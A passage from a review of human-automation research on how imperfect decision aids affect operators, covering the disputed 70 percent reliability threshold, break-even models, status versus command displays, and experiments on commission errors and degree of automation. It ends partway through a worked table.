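Rein and colleagues kept the four conditions but replaced the impact scores with Cohen's *d*, the difference between average aided and unaided performance divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large, and a negative value means that people did worse with the aid. They dropped studies that lacked a comparable unaided condition or enough detail, and added three that Wickens and Dixon had not used. This left 34 comparisons from 12 studies, and a fitted line of

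*d* = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64.

The line crosses zero at a reliability of 65 percent, close to the original 70, but the confidence interval runs from 39 to 72 percent. To calculate the interval, Rein and colleagues drew a million random resamples of the 34 comparisons and fitted a line to each. This method treats the comparisons as independent, but several often came from the same participants, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

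Reliability explained only 24 percent of the variation in effect size, and effects varied widely near the crossing. Aids with reliabilities of 64 to 67 percent produced effects ranging from −0.78 in a drone simulation to 3.23 in an artificial visual search task. Two very large effects from another search experiment also strongly influenced the line. Without them, the crossing moved only to 62 percent, but reliability explained just 13 percent of the variation.

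The estimate depends even more on the experiments that found harm. Only two of the 12 studies found any negative effects: Dixon and Wickens (2006), which used a drone simulation, and Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), which used a simplified flight task. They came from one research group and used similar tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that without these two studies, no crossing could be interpolated. The other ten studies supplied 24 comparisons, none negative.

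Those ten studies also tested no aid below 67 percent. Every comparison at 60 or 64 percent came from the two studies that found harm, so the pooled data cannot separate the effect of low reliability from the effect of that group's tasks. Dixon and Wickens (2006) gives some reason to suspect the tasks. Its average effect was about −0.58 with 64 percent reliable aids and still about −0.18 with an 80 percent reliable one. A straight line through those two averages would reach zero at about 87 percent. That figure is only rough, because neither of the two effects at 80 percent was significant, but nothing in the experiment suggests a break-even point near 70.

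The re-analysis found no reliable relation between effect size and the aid's hit rate (*r* = .18, p = .35) or its PPV (*r* = .18, p = .34). A higher false alarm rate seemed to go with worse performance (*r* = −.41, p = .06), but when Rein and colleagues removed four influential data points, the relation reversed (*r* = .42, p = .08). With so few studies, differences between tasks could easily hide an effect, so these results don't show that the type of error is unimportant.

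The analysis shows little about how often people err when an aid fails. For example, Rein and colleagues estimated an effect size of zero, from incomplete data, for the monitoring experiment by Skitka and colleagues, yet the students in that experiment erred on 53 percent of the cases on which their aid failed.

### What the accuracy figure counts

The reliability values on the regression's horizontal axis are also a problem, because they depend on what researchers count as a case. When a gauge stays normal for ten minutes and the alarm stays silent, an experimenter might record many correct silences, one, or none.

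The pooled studies calculated reliability in different ways. The drone aids in Dixon and Wickens (2006) had stated reliabilities of 64 and 80 percent. The hit rates and PPVs that Rein and colleagues list reproduce those figures only if correct silences are left out, so that reliability equals hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. A detection experiment by Hitchcock and colleagues (2003) counted correct silences. One of its aids found only 40 percent of the signals, and 60 percent of its alarms were false, yet its reliability was 95 percent because signals were rare. Under the formula that fits the drone aids, its reliability would be 25 percent. The regression places these aids on one scale, with the drone aids near the threshold and the Hitchcock aid far above it.

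Whether Conflict Probe passed depended on the same choice. The engineering data included about 17,000 pairs of aircraft, many of which came fairly close without a real conflict. The software's reliability was above the top of the confidence interval when Rein and colleagues gave it credit for every pair it had correctly left alone, and below the bottom when they gave it no credit for those pairs. They concluded that controllers would have to help decide which pairs belonged in the test, since correctly giving no alert should count only if it gives a controller useful information.

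### A simple break-even model

Some algebra shows why a universal threshold is unlikely even when everyone counts cases in the same way. Let *h* be a person's accuracy without the aid, *r* the aid's accuracy, and *a* the share of cases in which the person follows the aid. Assume that

- the person follows the aid equally often when it is right and when it is wrong;
- on the remaining cases, the person is as accurate as without the aid, again whether the aid is right or wrong;
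- all errors are equally bad, and only the aided task matters.

Then

aided accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *h* = *h* + *a* × (*r* − *h*).

The aid helps only if *r* is greater than *h*. How often the person follows it changes the size of the gain or loss but not the break-even point. The table shows what happens when three people with different unaided accuracies follow an aid on half of all cases.

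| Unaided accuracy | Break-even reliability | Accuracy with a 70% aid | Accuracy with an 80% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 85% |

A 70 percent reliable aid raises the first person's accuracy by 5 points, leaves the second person's unchanged, and lowers the third person's by 10 points. On this model, a 70 percent threshold found by pooling studies would mainly reflect how hard the experimenters happened to make their tasks.

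The model also shows why conditional error need not jump at the threshold. When the aid is wrong, the person errs on every case in which they follow it and on a share 1 − *h* of the others, so

conditional error rate = *a* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *h*).

The aid's accuracy does not appear in this formula. Someone with an unaided accuracy of 70 percent who follows the aid half the time errs in 65 percent of the cases where the aid fails, whether the aid is 50 or 95 percent accurate. If people follow more accurate aids more often, *a* rises with *r* and so does the conditional error rate, but there is no threshold where *r* equals *h*.

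### Costs of considering advice and benefits of judging it

Each assumption can fail, which moves the break-even point. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen considered the effect of time spent thinking about advice in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013), an analysis that dates from the late 1980s. In their example, an unaided person is right 60 percent of the time and the aid 70 percent. The person accepts half of the advice and, after rejecting the rest, has less time left and is right only 40 percent of the time. Aided accuracy is therefore 55 percent (0.5 × 70 percent plus 0.5 × 40 percent). The person would do better by always ignoring the aid (60 percent) or always obeying it (70 percent).

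If *k* is the person's accuracy after rejecting advice, the break-even reliability becomes

*r* = *h* + (*h* − *k*) × (1 − *a*) / *a*.

In the example, this is 80 percent, 20 points above the person's unaided accuracy.

People who can tell good advice from bad can benefit from a less reliable aid. Lehner and colleagues changed the example so that the person accepts 70 percent of correct advice and 30 percent of wrong advice. Aided accuracy rises to 66 percent, even though rejecting advice still takes time, and the break-even reliability falls from 80 to about 59 percent. In another example, the person accepts 90 percent of correct advice and 10 percent of wrong advice. Aided accuracy then reaches 68 percent with an aid that is right only 55 percent of the time, less often than the person.

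How well people can judge advice is therefore an important disagreement behind any proposed threshold. Lehner and colleagues argue that designers should assume people can't do this unless there is good evidence that they can. Otherwise, designers would be claiming that the less accurate of two problem solvers can spot the other's mistakes before working on the problem. This argument is persuasive for a difficult diagnosis but less so for an alarm that a glance at a gauge can confirm, since checking an answer may be much easier than finding it.

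The students in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues had some of this ability. Their unaided accuracy was about 84 percent, which is the break-even point under the simple model, but their actual error rates imply a break-even point of about 77 percent. By contrast, *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested people with a sensitive aid that also displayed a certainty level for its judgments. They performed close to the level predicted by the least efficient models of how a person and an aid might combine their judgments, while pairs of people worked together much more efficiently.

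Overlap between the person's information and the aid's also affects the result. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses a different threshold, the capability at which AI alone outperforms both an unaided person and a person with AI assistance. In this model, people treat the AI's information as new even when it repeats what they already know. If the overlap is severe, using AI alone becomes best as soon as it is more capable than the person. If the overlap is moderate, assistance is still useful at that point, and using AI alone becomes best only when it is more capable by some margin. This threshold therefore varies with the person and the information rather than being a fixed accuracy.

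Accuracy can be the wrong measure when some errors are more harmful than others. An aid that prevents ten false alarms but causes one additional miss raises accuracy, but it would do more harm than good if a miss were 20 times as harmful as a false alarm.

### Workload and aids below break-even

Wickens and Colcombe note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007) that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability falls below a threshold, which the paper puts at about 75 percent, even when they would do better to ignore it.

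Competing work can make it reasonable to follow an aid that is less accurate than the person using it. Suppose that following the aid frees time for other tasks, and that the person values the time saved on each case as much as a quarter of a correct decision. If their unaided accuracy is 90 percent, following the aid is worthwhile whenever its reliability exceeds 65 percent. A 70 percent reliable aid would then be worth using overall, although the error rate on cases where the person follows it would triple from 10 to 30 percent. High workload can also lower unaided accuracy, and with it the break-even point, so an aid that harms someone's performance when they have one task might improve it when they have three.

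People may also keep using an aid because they don't know whether it helps. When an alarm catches a failure, the operator sees the benefit but doesn't know whether they would have noticed the failure anyway. A loud alarm also interrupts people even if they have decided not to trust it.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tested the effect of workload directly. Student pilots flew a simulated drone to a series of targets, searched for camouflaged objects on the way, and watched gauges for ten system failures, each lasting 30 seconds. Different groups had no alarm, a perfect alarm, or one of two alarms described as 60 percent reliable. The false-alarm-prone alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the miss-prone alarm missed three failures and gave one false alarm.

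| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | 60%, false-alarm-prone | 60%, miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

At low workload, both 60 percent reliable alarms helped, because pilots responded more than twice as fast and still caught every failure. At high workload, while pilots were inspecting images, the same alarms were very harmful. The break-even reliability for the same device and pilots was thus below 60 percent in the low-workload part of the flight and above 60 percent in the high-workload part.

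Pilots with the false-alarm-prone alarm caught 42 percent of the failures, which simple obedience does not seem to explain. The alarm sounded for nine of the ten failures, so a pilot who always obeyed it should have caught about 90 percent, and a pilot who ignored it could have matched the unaided group's 92 percent. As in the example by Lehner and colleagues, partly trusting the aid was worse than always or never following it. The comparison is rough, because the alarm's errors may not have been spread evenly over the two workload levels and each pilot met only a few failures at high workload.

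Eye tracking helps explain the delay. After an alarm during image inspection, pilots with the perfect system took 4.5 seconds on average to look at the gauges, while those with the false-alarm-prone system took 16 seconds and then seem to have examined the gauges for several more seconds before responding. Pilots with the miss-prone system looked quickly when the alarm sounded. During quieter periods, they spent 18.6 percent of their time looking at the gauges, compared with 13 percent for the unaided group, so they clearly knew that the alarm might stay silent. They may have stopped looking when busy and waited for the alarm, but the reported viewing times cover only the quieter periods.

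The pilots also gained little on other tasks. At low workload, the unaided group found 89 percent of the camouflaged objects, compared with 75 percent for the false-alarm-prone group and 61 percent for the miss-prone group, although the differences were only marginally significant (p = .10). The pilots may have depended on the alarms to save effort, but this strategy did not succeed in this simulation.

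### Two aids with the same accuracy

A later experiment separates overall harm from conditional error more clearly. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, the report version of their 2007 article, gave 32 students a tracking task and a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. To spot a failure, students had to work out whether the needle had left a safe range that changed every 30 seconds. Failures occurred on half of the trials. Some students had no aid, some had a perfect one, and the rest had a 60 percent reliable aid that made either only false alarms or only misses.

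Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were worse than unaided students at distinguishing failures from normal readings. Their average sensitivity (higher is better) was 2.04, compared with 3.03 for unaided students, and they took more than twice as long to respond. Students with the miss-prone aid had a sensitivity of 2.61, which was not detectably different from the unaided group's. The two groups with imperfect aids combined tracked less accurately than the unaided group, so even the miss-prone aid probably hurt performance.

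The two aids were equally accurate, but their conditional error rates differed. Students went along with 35 percent of false alarms but only 5 percent of misses. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid rejected nearly two-thirds of its false alarms, but still did badly overall because they faced 32 of them in 80 trials. At 35 percent, that comes to about 11 errors each. An aid can fall below break-even because it fails often, even when people catch most of its failures.

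False alarms are not always worse than misses. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a tracking task while a 75 percent reliable alert warned of conflicts with other aircraft. In one experiment the alert made about as many misses as false alarms, and in the other it made four times as many false alarms as misses. Pilots detected conflicts much better when the alert made mostly false alarms, with a sensitivity of 3.38 compared with 1.89, and also tracked more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of this improvement. In four experiments with a similar display, Colcombe's dissertation found instead that more false alarms worsened performance on concurrent tracking and memory tasks.

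These alert experiments show that two aids with 75 percent accuracy can lead to very different results. They do not locate a break-even point, because neither of the two experiments in the article had an unaided group. The tasks also differed in how quickly the evidence developed. Pilots who delayed their response to a doubtful conflict alert had more time to see where the other aircraft was going, whereas the students with the difficult gauge gained nothing obvious by waiting.

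### Later tests, including AI aids

Few later experiments have tested the threshold directly. Onnasch (2015) varied reliability together with the stage of automation, so it did not test the threshold alone. Other experiments tested a single level of accuracy, which can show whether an aid helped at that level but not the level below which it would stop helping.

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) describes one such test exactly at the claimed threshold, a fault-detection experiment with AI that was 70 percent reliable. Again, two equally accurate aids had different effects. As Wickens and Dixon would predict, the version that gave no explanation did not improve performance over manual inspection. The version with explanatory visual cues made people both faster and more accurate than manual inspection, and neither the cues' misses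 nor their false alarms seriously harmed performance. The cues may have made the AI's output easier to check, helping people tell its correct judgments from its wrong ones, which would lower the break-even point.

In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), people searched for targets with cues in an augmented-reality headset. When the cues were wrong 17 percent of the time, people were less accurate than with perfect cues but more accurate than with no cues. Both the simple model and a fixed 70 percent threshold predict this benefit, because the cues were more accurate than people searching alone and well above 70 percent reliable, so the result can't distinguish between them. A better test would give 83 percent reliable cues to people who were already 95 percent accurate, since the cues would help them if the threshold were universal but hurt them if the simple model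 were correct.

Some researchers treat the 70 percent threshold as an established fact about people. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes an experiment with an AI that was 60 percent accurate, a level chosen to be below the "standard 70% threshold" at which poor automation begins to affect people. Wickens and Dixon claimed only that automation helps on average above 70 percent and harms below it, not that it has no effect above that level. The paper treats agreement with the AI on 60 percent of decisions as ideal, and participants who had information about the surrounding conditions agreed with it on 55 to 70 percent. But an overall agreement rate can't show how often participants accepted the AI's wrong suggestions.

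## Errors after wrong information and wrong recommendations

Aids differ in accuracy and in what they tell the user. A cockpit icing system could report ice on the tail and leave the response to the pilot, or it could recommend a response. Aviation researchers call the first a status display and the second a command display. A command display has a higher degree of automation because it also automates decision selection. If pilots catch wrong reports more often than wrong recommendations, the two displays will produce different conditional error rates even when they are equally accurate.

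### Why a recommendation may be harder to check

A pilot without an aid notices that something is odd, works out the cause, chooses a response and carries it out. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, point out that a command display saves the crew the step from diagnosis to choosing an action. That step takes time, but it also gives the pilot a chance to catch a mistake. To choose a response, a pilot has to think about what tail ice would do to the aircraft, and may then notice that the aircraft isn't behaving that way. A pilot who starts from a recommendation can act without forming a view of the situation, and so may have nothing to check the recommendation against.

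A simple model separates the two chances to catch the mistake. Suppose the aid has misdiagnosed a problem. Let *p* be the probability that the user catches this by comparing the diagnosis with the raw data, and *q* the probability that a user who missed it there catches it while choosing a response. Then

conditional error rate = (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*).

If *p* and *q* are both 30 percent, users err on 49 percent of wrong diagnoses. If a recommendation cuts *q* to 5 percent but users still compare the diagnosis with the raw data as well as before, so that *p* stays at 30 percent, the error rate rises to about 67 percent. If the recommendation also makes them look at the data less carefully, so that *p* falls to 15 percent, the error rate reaches 81 percent.

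Under the model, a recommendation also does little extra harm when *q* is already close to zero, as it is when the diagnosis determines the response. For example, if a warning panel reports a blown fuse, the user replaces the fuse, and a further message telling the user to do so removes no real thinking.

One might expect the opposite effect, because a recommendation can expose a wrong diagnosis. For example, a doctor who would have accepted a diagnosis of bacterial infection might question it when the software recommends a drug that the patient took last week without improving. A recommendation also saves time that the user could spend checking.

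Scoring can also create an apparent difference. Someone who believes a wrong diagnosis may still happen to choose a harmless response, whereas someone who follows a wrong recommendation makes the error that the experimenter is counting. Command displays could therefore produce more errors even if users believed both displays equally. A system that recommends actions can also fail by diagnosing the problem correctly but choosing a bad response. This makes failures more common, but it doesn't show that people are worse at catching each one.

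### Status and command displays

In an early comparison, *Status or Recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990), participants identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them, using an aid that sometimes gave wrong output. The aid's mistakes harmed participants' performance more when it recommended what to do than when it supplied only the aircraft's status.

The best-known test, reported in Sarter and Schroeder's *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), divided 27 professional pilots equally among a status display, a command display and no decision aid. According to Bragg and colleagues, whose project included this experiment, each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. The status display showed where the ice was, and the command display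 showed the appropriate response. The ice's location matters because wing and tailplane stalls require roughly opposite control movements.

The aid again failed by giving wrong output. Its information was 70 percent reliable, so it would have been wrong on about six of the 20 approaches. Pilots could detect these errors from the shaking of the airframe or the controls, which the simulator reproduced. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarizes the experiment and attributes the harm mainly to pilots who followed the aid even though these physical cues contradicted it.

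Bragg and colleagues report how often the aircraft stalled:

| Condition | Approaches with a stall |
|---|---|
| No decision aid | 30% |
| Accurate information | 18% |
| Inaccurate information | 89% |

Wrong information nearly tripled the stall rate. If these percentages apply to all the approaches, an aid that is 70 percent reliable would lead to stalls on about 39 percent of them (0.3 × 89 percent + 0.7 × 18 percent), which is worse than having no aid. At the same rates, the aid would need to be about 83 percent reliable to match having no aid. Stall rates do not directly measure commission errors, however, because some pilots may have stalled after rejecting the wrong advice, and others may have followed it without stalling.

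Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information was especially harmful with the command display, and Manzey and colleagues report that the difference between the displays was statistically significant. The stall figures combine the two displays, but they limit how large the difference in stall rates could have been. If the two groups contributed equally to the combined 89 percent stall rate, the status display's rate must have been at least 78 percent, because the command display's rate could not have exceeded 100 percent. The gap could then be at most 22 points, and pilots with a wrong status display would still have stalled at least 48 points more often than pilots with no aid. Moving from a command display to a status display would therefore have removed less than half of the increase in stalls.

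The groups were also small, with nine pilots each, so one or two pilots who were unusually inclined to follow the aid could have changed a group's average substantially. The result is still valuable because the participants were professionals and had independent evidence about the ice, though that evidence was hard to interpret.

Wrong information also harmed performance more when the type of icing was unfamiliar. This fits the proposed mechanism, because a pilot who doesn't know what tail ice feels like can't easily recognise that the information is wrong. Pilots may have even less evidence on real flights. In a survey of regional airline pilots by Bragg and colleagues, 93 percent of the 386 respondents said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, but pilots cannot always see every surface where it forms.

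Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But Bragg and colleagues suggest that a command display may be better when a pilot must react at once, for example to a stall, even if its advice is sometimes wrong. They suggest that a status display may be better when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. The disagreement is partly about the harm delay can cause, which a conditional error rate does not measure. Rovira and colleagues later varied the aid's accuracy in a military command task and found a similar disadvantage for recommendations.

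### One wrong diagnosis with three kinds of support

Manzey and colleagues found a different result in Berlin. Their 56 participants, all engineering students, supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When an alarm signaled a fault, they had to find its cause, order the right repair, and keep the system stable during the minute the repair took. At the same time, they had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond to a communication signal.

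One group of 14 worked without an aid throughout. Three other groups of 14 had different aids:

- The first displayed a diagnosis.
- The second displayed a diagnosis and a list of recommended actions.
- The third displayed the same information and carried out the actions once the participant confirmed them.

The experiment had five 40-minute blocks, with the aids available in the second, third and fourth. The aids correctly diagnosed 18 faults and then gave one wrong diagnosis, which was the only failure each participant experienced. The experimenters had warned participants that the aid was not perfectly reliable and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

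| Support | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Time to correct repair order on other faults |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 (43%) | 28.3 s |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 7 of 14 (50%) | 28.5 s |
| Diagnosis, recommended actions and automatic execution | 5 of 14 (36%) | 20.9 s |

Error rates did not differ significantly among the three groups with an aid, so additional automation after the diagnosis had no detectable effect. Of the 14 participants without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the aids' wrong diagnosis raised the error rate from 7 percent to an average of 43 percent.

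These groups are too small to show that the form of support makes no difference. The seven-point gap between the first two groups is compatible with a true error rate from about 27 points lower with recommended actions to 39 points higher. An experiment with one failure per person would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in errors from 40 to 60 percent.

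The design also gave the proposed mechanism little opportunity to affect errors. All three aids supplied the same wrong diagnosis, and once a participant accepted it, the choice of repair order followed almost automatically. The list of recommended actions mostly concerned how to manage the system after that choice. In the model's terms, *q* was probably close to zero in every group. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether a recommendation is harder to reject than plain information, though it is a good test of whether automating the later steps makes people accept a diagnosis more readily.

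The icing experiment also differed in how hard it was to check the aid. In the life-support task, the raw data always clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis, and participants could reach most of the data with a few mouse clicks. The pilots in the icing experiment had to interpret vibrations under time pressure. A wrong recommendation may cause more errors in those conditions because the user has more interpreting to do and so can skip more of it.

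### Less checking without more errors

The three groups had similar error rates, but participants with automatic execution spent less time on verification than those with a diagnosis only. Manzey and colleagues recorded every reading that participants opened before they ordered a repair. Participants in all groups examined about 94 percent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis.

The difference in what they checked appeared only for the most complicated faults. To confirm those diagnoses, participants had to intervene in the system and see how it responded. Participants with automatic execution usually looked at the readings but skipped the interventions. They had grown used to the aid acting for them after the diagnosis, and seem to have carried this habit into the diagnosis.

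Participants also didn't use the time that the aid saved to check its diagnosis more thoroughly. With automatic execution, they ordered repairs about eight seconds sooner, even though they had the same diagnosis to check.

An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), which Manzey and colleagues describe, found the reverse in essentially the same task. Its most automated aid repaired a fault by itself unless the participant vetoed the repair within a fixed time. Participants with that aid spent more time cross-checking than those who had to carry out the recommended actions themselves, possibly because the aid waited the full time even if they agreed quickly. In the later experiment, confirming the recommendation started the repair at once. The rules for accepting a recommendation may therefore affect checking as much as the degree of automation does. However, Manzey and colleagues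 caution that differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make the earlier result hard to interpret.

### Looking at the evidence without noticing it

In the first Berlin experiment, 11 of the 18 participants who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it, so failing to check does not explain most of the errors. Participants who caught the mistake spent more time on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because they noticed that something didn't fit, while those who missed it went through the readings at their usual speed.

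Manzey and colleagues investigated this in a second experiment with 88 students. All of them used the aid with automatic execution, so the experiment does not compare forms of support. After each participant accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked which readings the participant had examined and what those readings had shown.

Eleven participants followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not examined all the necessary readings. Four had examined them but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fit the wrong diagnosis, although the actual flow was much lower. Only one of the eleven followed the diagnosis while aware that the readings contradicted it. Of the 77 participants who caught the mistake, only 4 could not recall all the readings they had checked.

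Skitka's definition of a commission error covered people who did not check and people who overrode contrary evidence. These four participants fit neither description, because they checked as instructed but stopped paying attention to the results. A record of which screens an operator opened can therefore overstate how well the operator checked.

It also affects the argument about recommendations. If most errors arise because users take in too little of the raw data, they go wrong before they choose an action. Leaving that choice to them would then help only if it made them look at the evidence again. The diagnosis-only group in the first experiment had to plan their own actions, but this did not measurably protect them, perhaps because they planned only after accepting the diagnosis.

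Having already seen the aid fail had a clearer effect than the form of support. In the second experiment, 9 of 44 participants followed the wrong diagnosis when it was the aid's first failure, compared with 2 of 44 who had already seen one. Whether participants had received 5 or 20 correct diagnoses beforehand made no detectable difference.

Error rates also varied considerably between experiments, even with the same aid. Participants with automatic execution followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis in 36 percent of cases in the first experiment and 20 percent in the second. Manzey and colleagues also summarise two earlier experiments with a similar aid, which found rates of 21 and 75 percent. These differences between experiments are larger than those among the three kinds of support, so an analyst should hesitate to compare a status display from one experiment with a command display from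 another.

### The same comparison after a night without sleep

The Berlin laboratory also compared forms of support in sleep-deprived people. Thirty-two engineering students used either the diagnosis-only aid or the aid with automatic execution. Each student completed one session during the day and another between 4 and 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session, after 36 correct ones. The second session was during the day for half the students and at night for the other half.

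Seven of the 16 students tested during the day followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with one of the 16 tested at night. The sleepy night group had checked more of the necessary readings (97 percent versus 92 percent) and taken longer to do so. They may have been compensating for tiredness, or using the checks to stay awake. They also responded more slowly on a secondary task and rated the work as taking more effort.

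The degree of automation had no detectable effect on commission errors or checking, but with only eight errors in total, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Both aids gave the same diagnosis, as in the first Berlin experiment, so the result adds evidence about automating the later steps, not about replacing information with advice.

The students who made errors during the day behaved somewhat differently from those in the first experiment. On the wrong diagnosis, they examined an average of only 62 percent of the necessary readings, whereas the students who caught it examined all of them. Evidently, people using the same aid can make commission errors either because they check too few readings or because they check inattentively. A feature that makes readings easier to open might reduce incomplete checking without helping people who already open them but miss the contradiction.

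### When the automation stops working

More automation harmed performance more clearly in Berlin when participants had no aid at all. In the last block of the first experiment, every participant had to diagnose and manage faults by hand. The two groups that had carried out the actions themselves kept oxygen within its limits considerably better than they had at the start. The group with automatic execution did slightly worse than at the start, and its difference from the other two groups was statistically significant. That group's ability to diagnose faults had not suffered.

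So the loss was limited to the skill the aid had taken over. In the sleep experiment, students with automatic execution also had more trouble returning to manual work at night than during the day, while students with the diagnosis-only aid did not. The sleepy students were the least likely to follow wrong diagnoses, but those who had been using the most automated aid had the most trouble working without it.

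Tatasciore and colleagues (2020), in *The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation*, examined both kinds of failure in one task. Students tracked vessels around a simulated submarine. The less automated aid helped them gather and analyse information, while the more automated aid recommended decisions. Late in the task, the experimenters either removed the aid unexpectedly or had it give incorrect advice. Students coped when they knew that either aid was off, and when the more automated aid gave incorrect advice. The more automated aid improved routine performance and reduced workload, and students' situation awareness and return-to-manual performance were no worse than with the less automated aid. As in the Berlin experiments, automating a later stage did not have the expected drawbacks.

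A robotic arm experiment suggests the opposite. In *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, Li and colleagues (2014) had 36 participants act as payload specialists on a space mission and steer a simulated arm to a series of positions. Automation at varying stages recommended camera views and helped control the arm's path. Later stages improved performance and reduced workload during routine work, but severely impaired performance when the automation failed.

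In some of Li and colleagues' scenarios, the automation controlling the arm's path failed, and in others a separate hazard-avoidance function failed. In their summary, they do not distinguish automation that steers the arm wrongly from automation that stops, and they attribute the danger both to failures that go unnoticed and to failures that are hard to recover from. Not noticing a failure would be an error of detection, while difficulty recovering would be a problem of skill or time. The hazard-avoidance failure resembles an alarm that fails to sound more than a wrong recommendation. An operator who had been steering the arm would probably have been watching for obstacles anyway, whereas one supervising an automatic path might have been relying on the function that failed.

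The experiment therefore supports the general claim that later-stage automation can make failures more damaging, but it does not estimate how often people follow a wrong recommendation. The robotic arm also keeps moving while the operator decides what to do. Someone who doubts a diagnosis in the life-support task can check for another ten seconds, but someone supervising the arm may already be too late to prevent a collision. This loss of time could explain part of the extra damage at later stages, even if operators notice both kinds of failure equally well.

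### AI systems that support the reasoning instead of giving the answer

Designers of AI decision aids face the same choice between helping a user assess the situation and recommending an answer. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes a study of diversions, in which pilots must choose another airport to land at. Thirty-two professional pilots worked in a realistic setting with either recommendations or "continuous support", which helped them assess the surrounding options as they went along.

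The study's distinction between forward and backward reasoning resembles the mechanism proposed for status and command displays. A pilot reasoning forward starts with the facts, considers which airports are available, compares their risks and benefits, and decides. A pilot who starts with a recommended airport has to work backward, looking for reasons to accept or reject it. Continuous support helped pilots reason forward and think beyond the limits of the system, although this could be disrupted. Pilots also decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations.

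This is some evidence that people can receive a recommendation and still make their own assessment, if they have already begun it. The order in which information and advice appear may matter most. If so, a display that withheld its recommendation for a few seconds might preserve some of the protection of a status display. But faster decisions and broader thinking do not show how often pilots would divert to the wrong airport on bad advice. The Berlin participants, after all, followed the right checking procedure and still missed what the readings showed.

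Other AI experiments add evidence to the AI's answer instead of replacing the answer with evidence. For example, the fault-inspection experiment discussed earlier added explanatory cues to the AI's output, so it does not show how inspectors would have performed if they had seen only the cues and made the classification themselves.

A fair comparison would have to hold the failure constant, which is difficult when the form of support changes how the failure looks. Suppose an AI system overlooks a tumour in a mammogram. If it only highlights suspicious areas, the radiologist sees an unmarked image and is left to search it as usual. If it gives a verdict, the radiologist sees an incorrect "no cancer", so comparing the two systems also means comparing missing output with wrong output. The problem is smaller for false alarms, where one system could highlight a harmless area and the other could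 call the same area malignant.

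## The meta-analysis of degree of automation

Experiments on degree of automation have produced conflicting results, and many had too few participants to detect a moderate difference. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 18 of them in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014) to test the lumberjack effect, which predicts that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. The effect is named for the idea that taller trees fall farther.

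The data support the claim that people who have used a more automated system tend to do worse when they have to take over by hand. Much of the evidence for this comes from two experiments in one laboratory. The claim is narrower than the one Onnasch and colleagues said the results "fairly conclusively" confirm. The meta-analysis does not estimate whether people are more likely to follow wrong output from a more automated aid.

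Researchers have used the same analogy for other claims. Onnasch and colleagues, citing the analysis by Wickens and Dixon, note that it also seems to fit the reliability of alarms. In a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) gives a simpler version, in which automation helps when it is correct and hurts when it fails. An experiment that compares one aid with no aid, like the one by Skitka and colleagues, can test that version, but testing the claim about degree of automation requires at least two aids that differ in degree.

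### Turning experiments into ranks

Onnasch et al. searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards, and asked colleagues for reports that were not commercially published. A study qualified if it compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure. They ranked the aids within each study from least to most automated, starting at 1, and reserved 0 for unaided work. No study compared an aid with a higher level of automation at an earlier stage to one with a lower level at a later stage, so they never had to rank two aids that have no clear order.

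They then ranked the conditions by performance, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. For example, if people did significantly better with one of three aids than with the other two, and those two did not differ significantly, the best aid got a 3 and the others got 1.5 each.

Kendall's tau measures how well two sets of ranks agree. Take every pair of conditions in a study. A pair is concordant if people did better in the more automated condition, and discordant if they did worse. Then

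tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / √(*A* × *B*),

where *A* is the number of pairs that differ in degree of automation and *B* is the number that differ in performance. Tau is 1 if performance always improves with more automation and −1 if it always gets worse.

For example, when participants in the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues had to work by hand again, only the group that had used automatic execution controlled the oxygen level worse than it had at the start.

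| Pair of aids | Performance without the aid | Type of pair |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only, and diagnosis with recommended actions | Tie | Neither |
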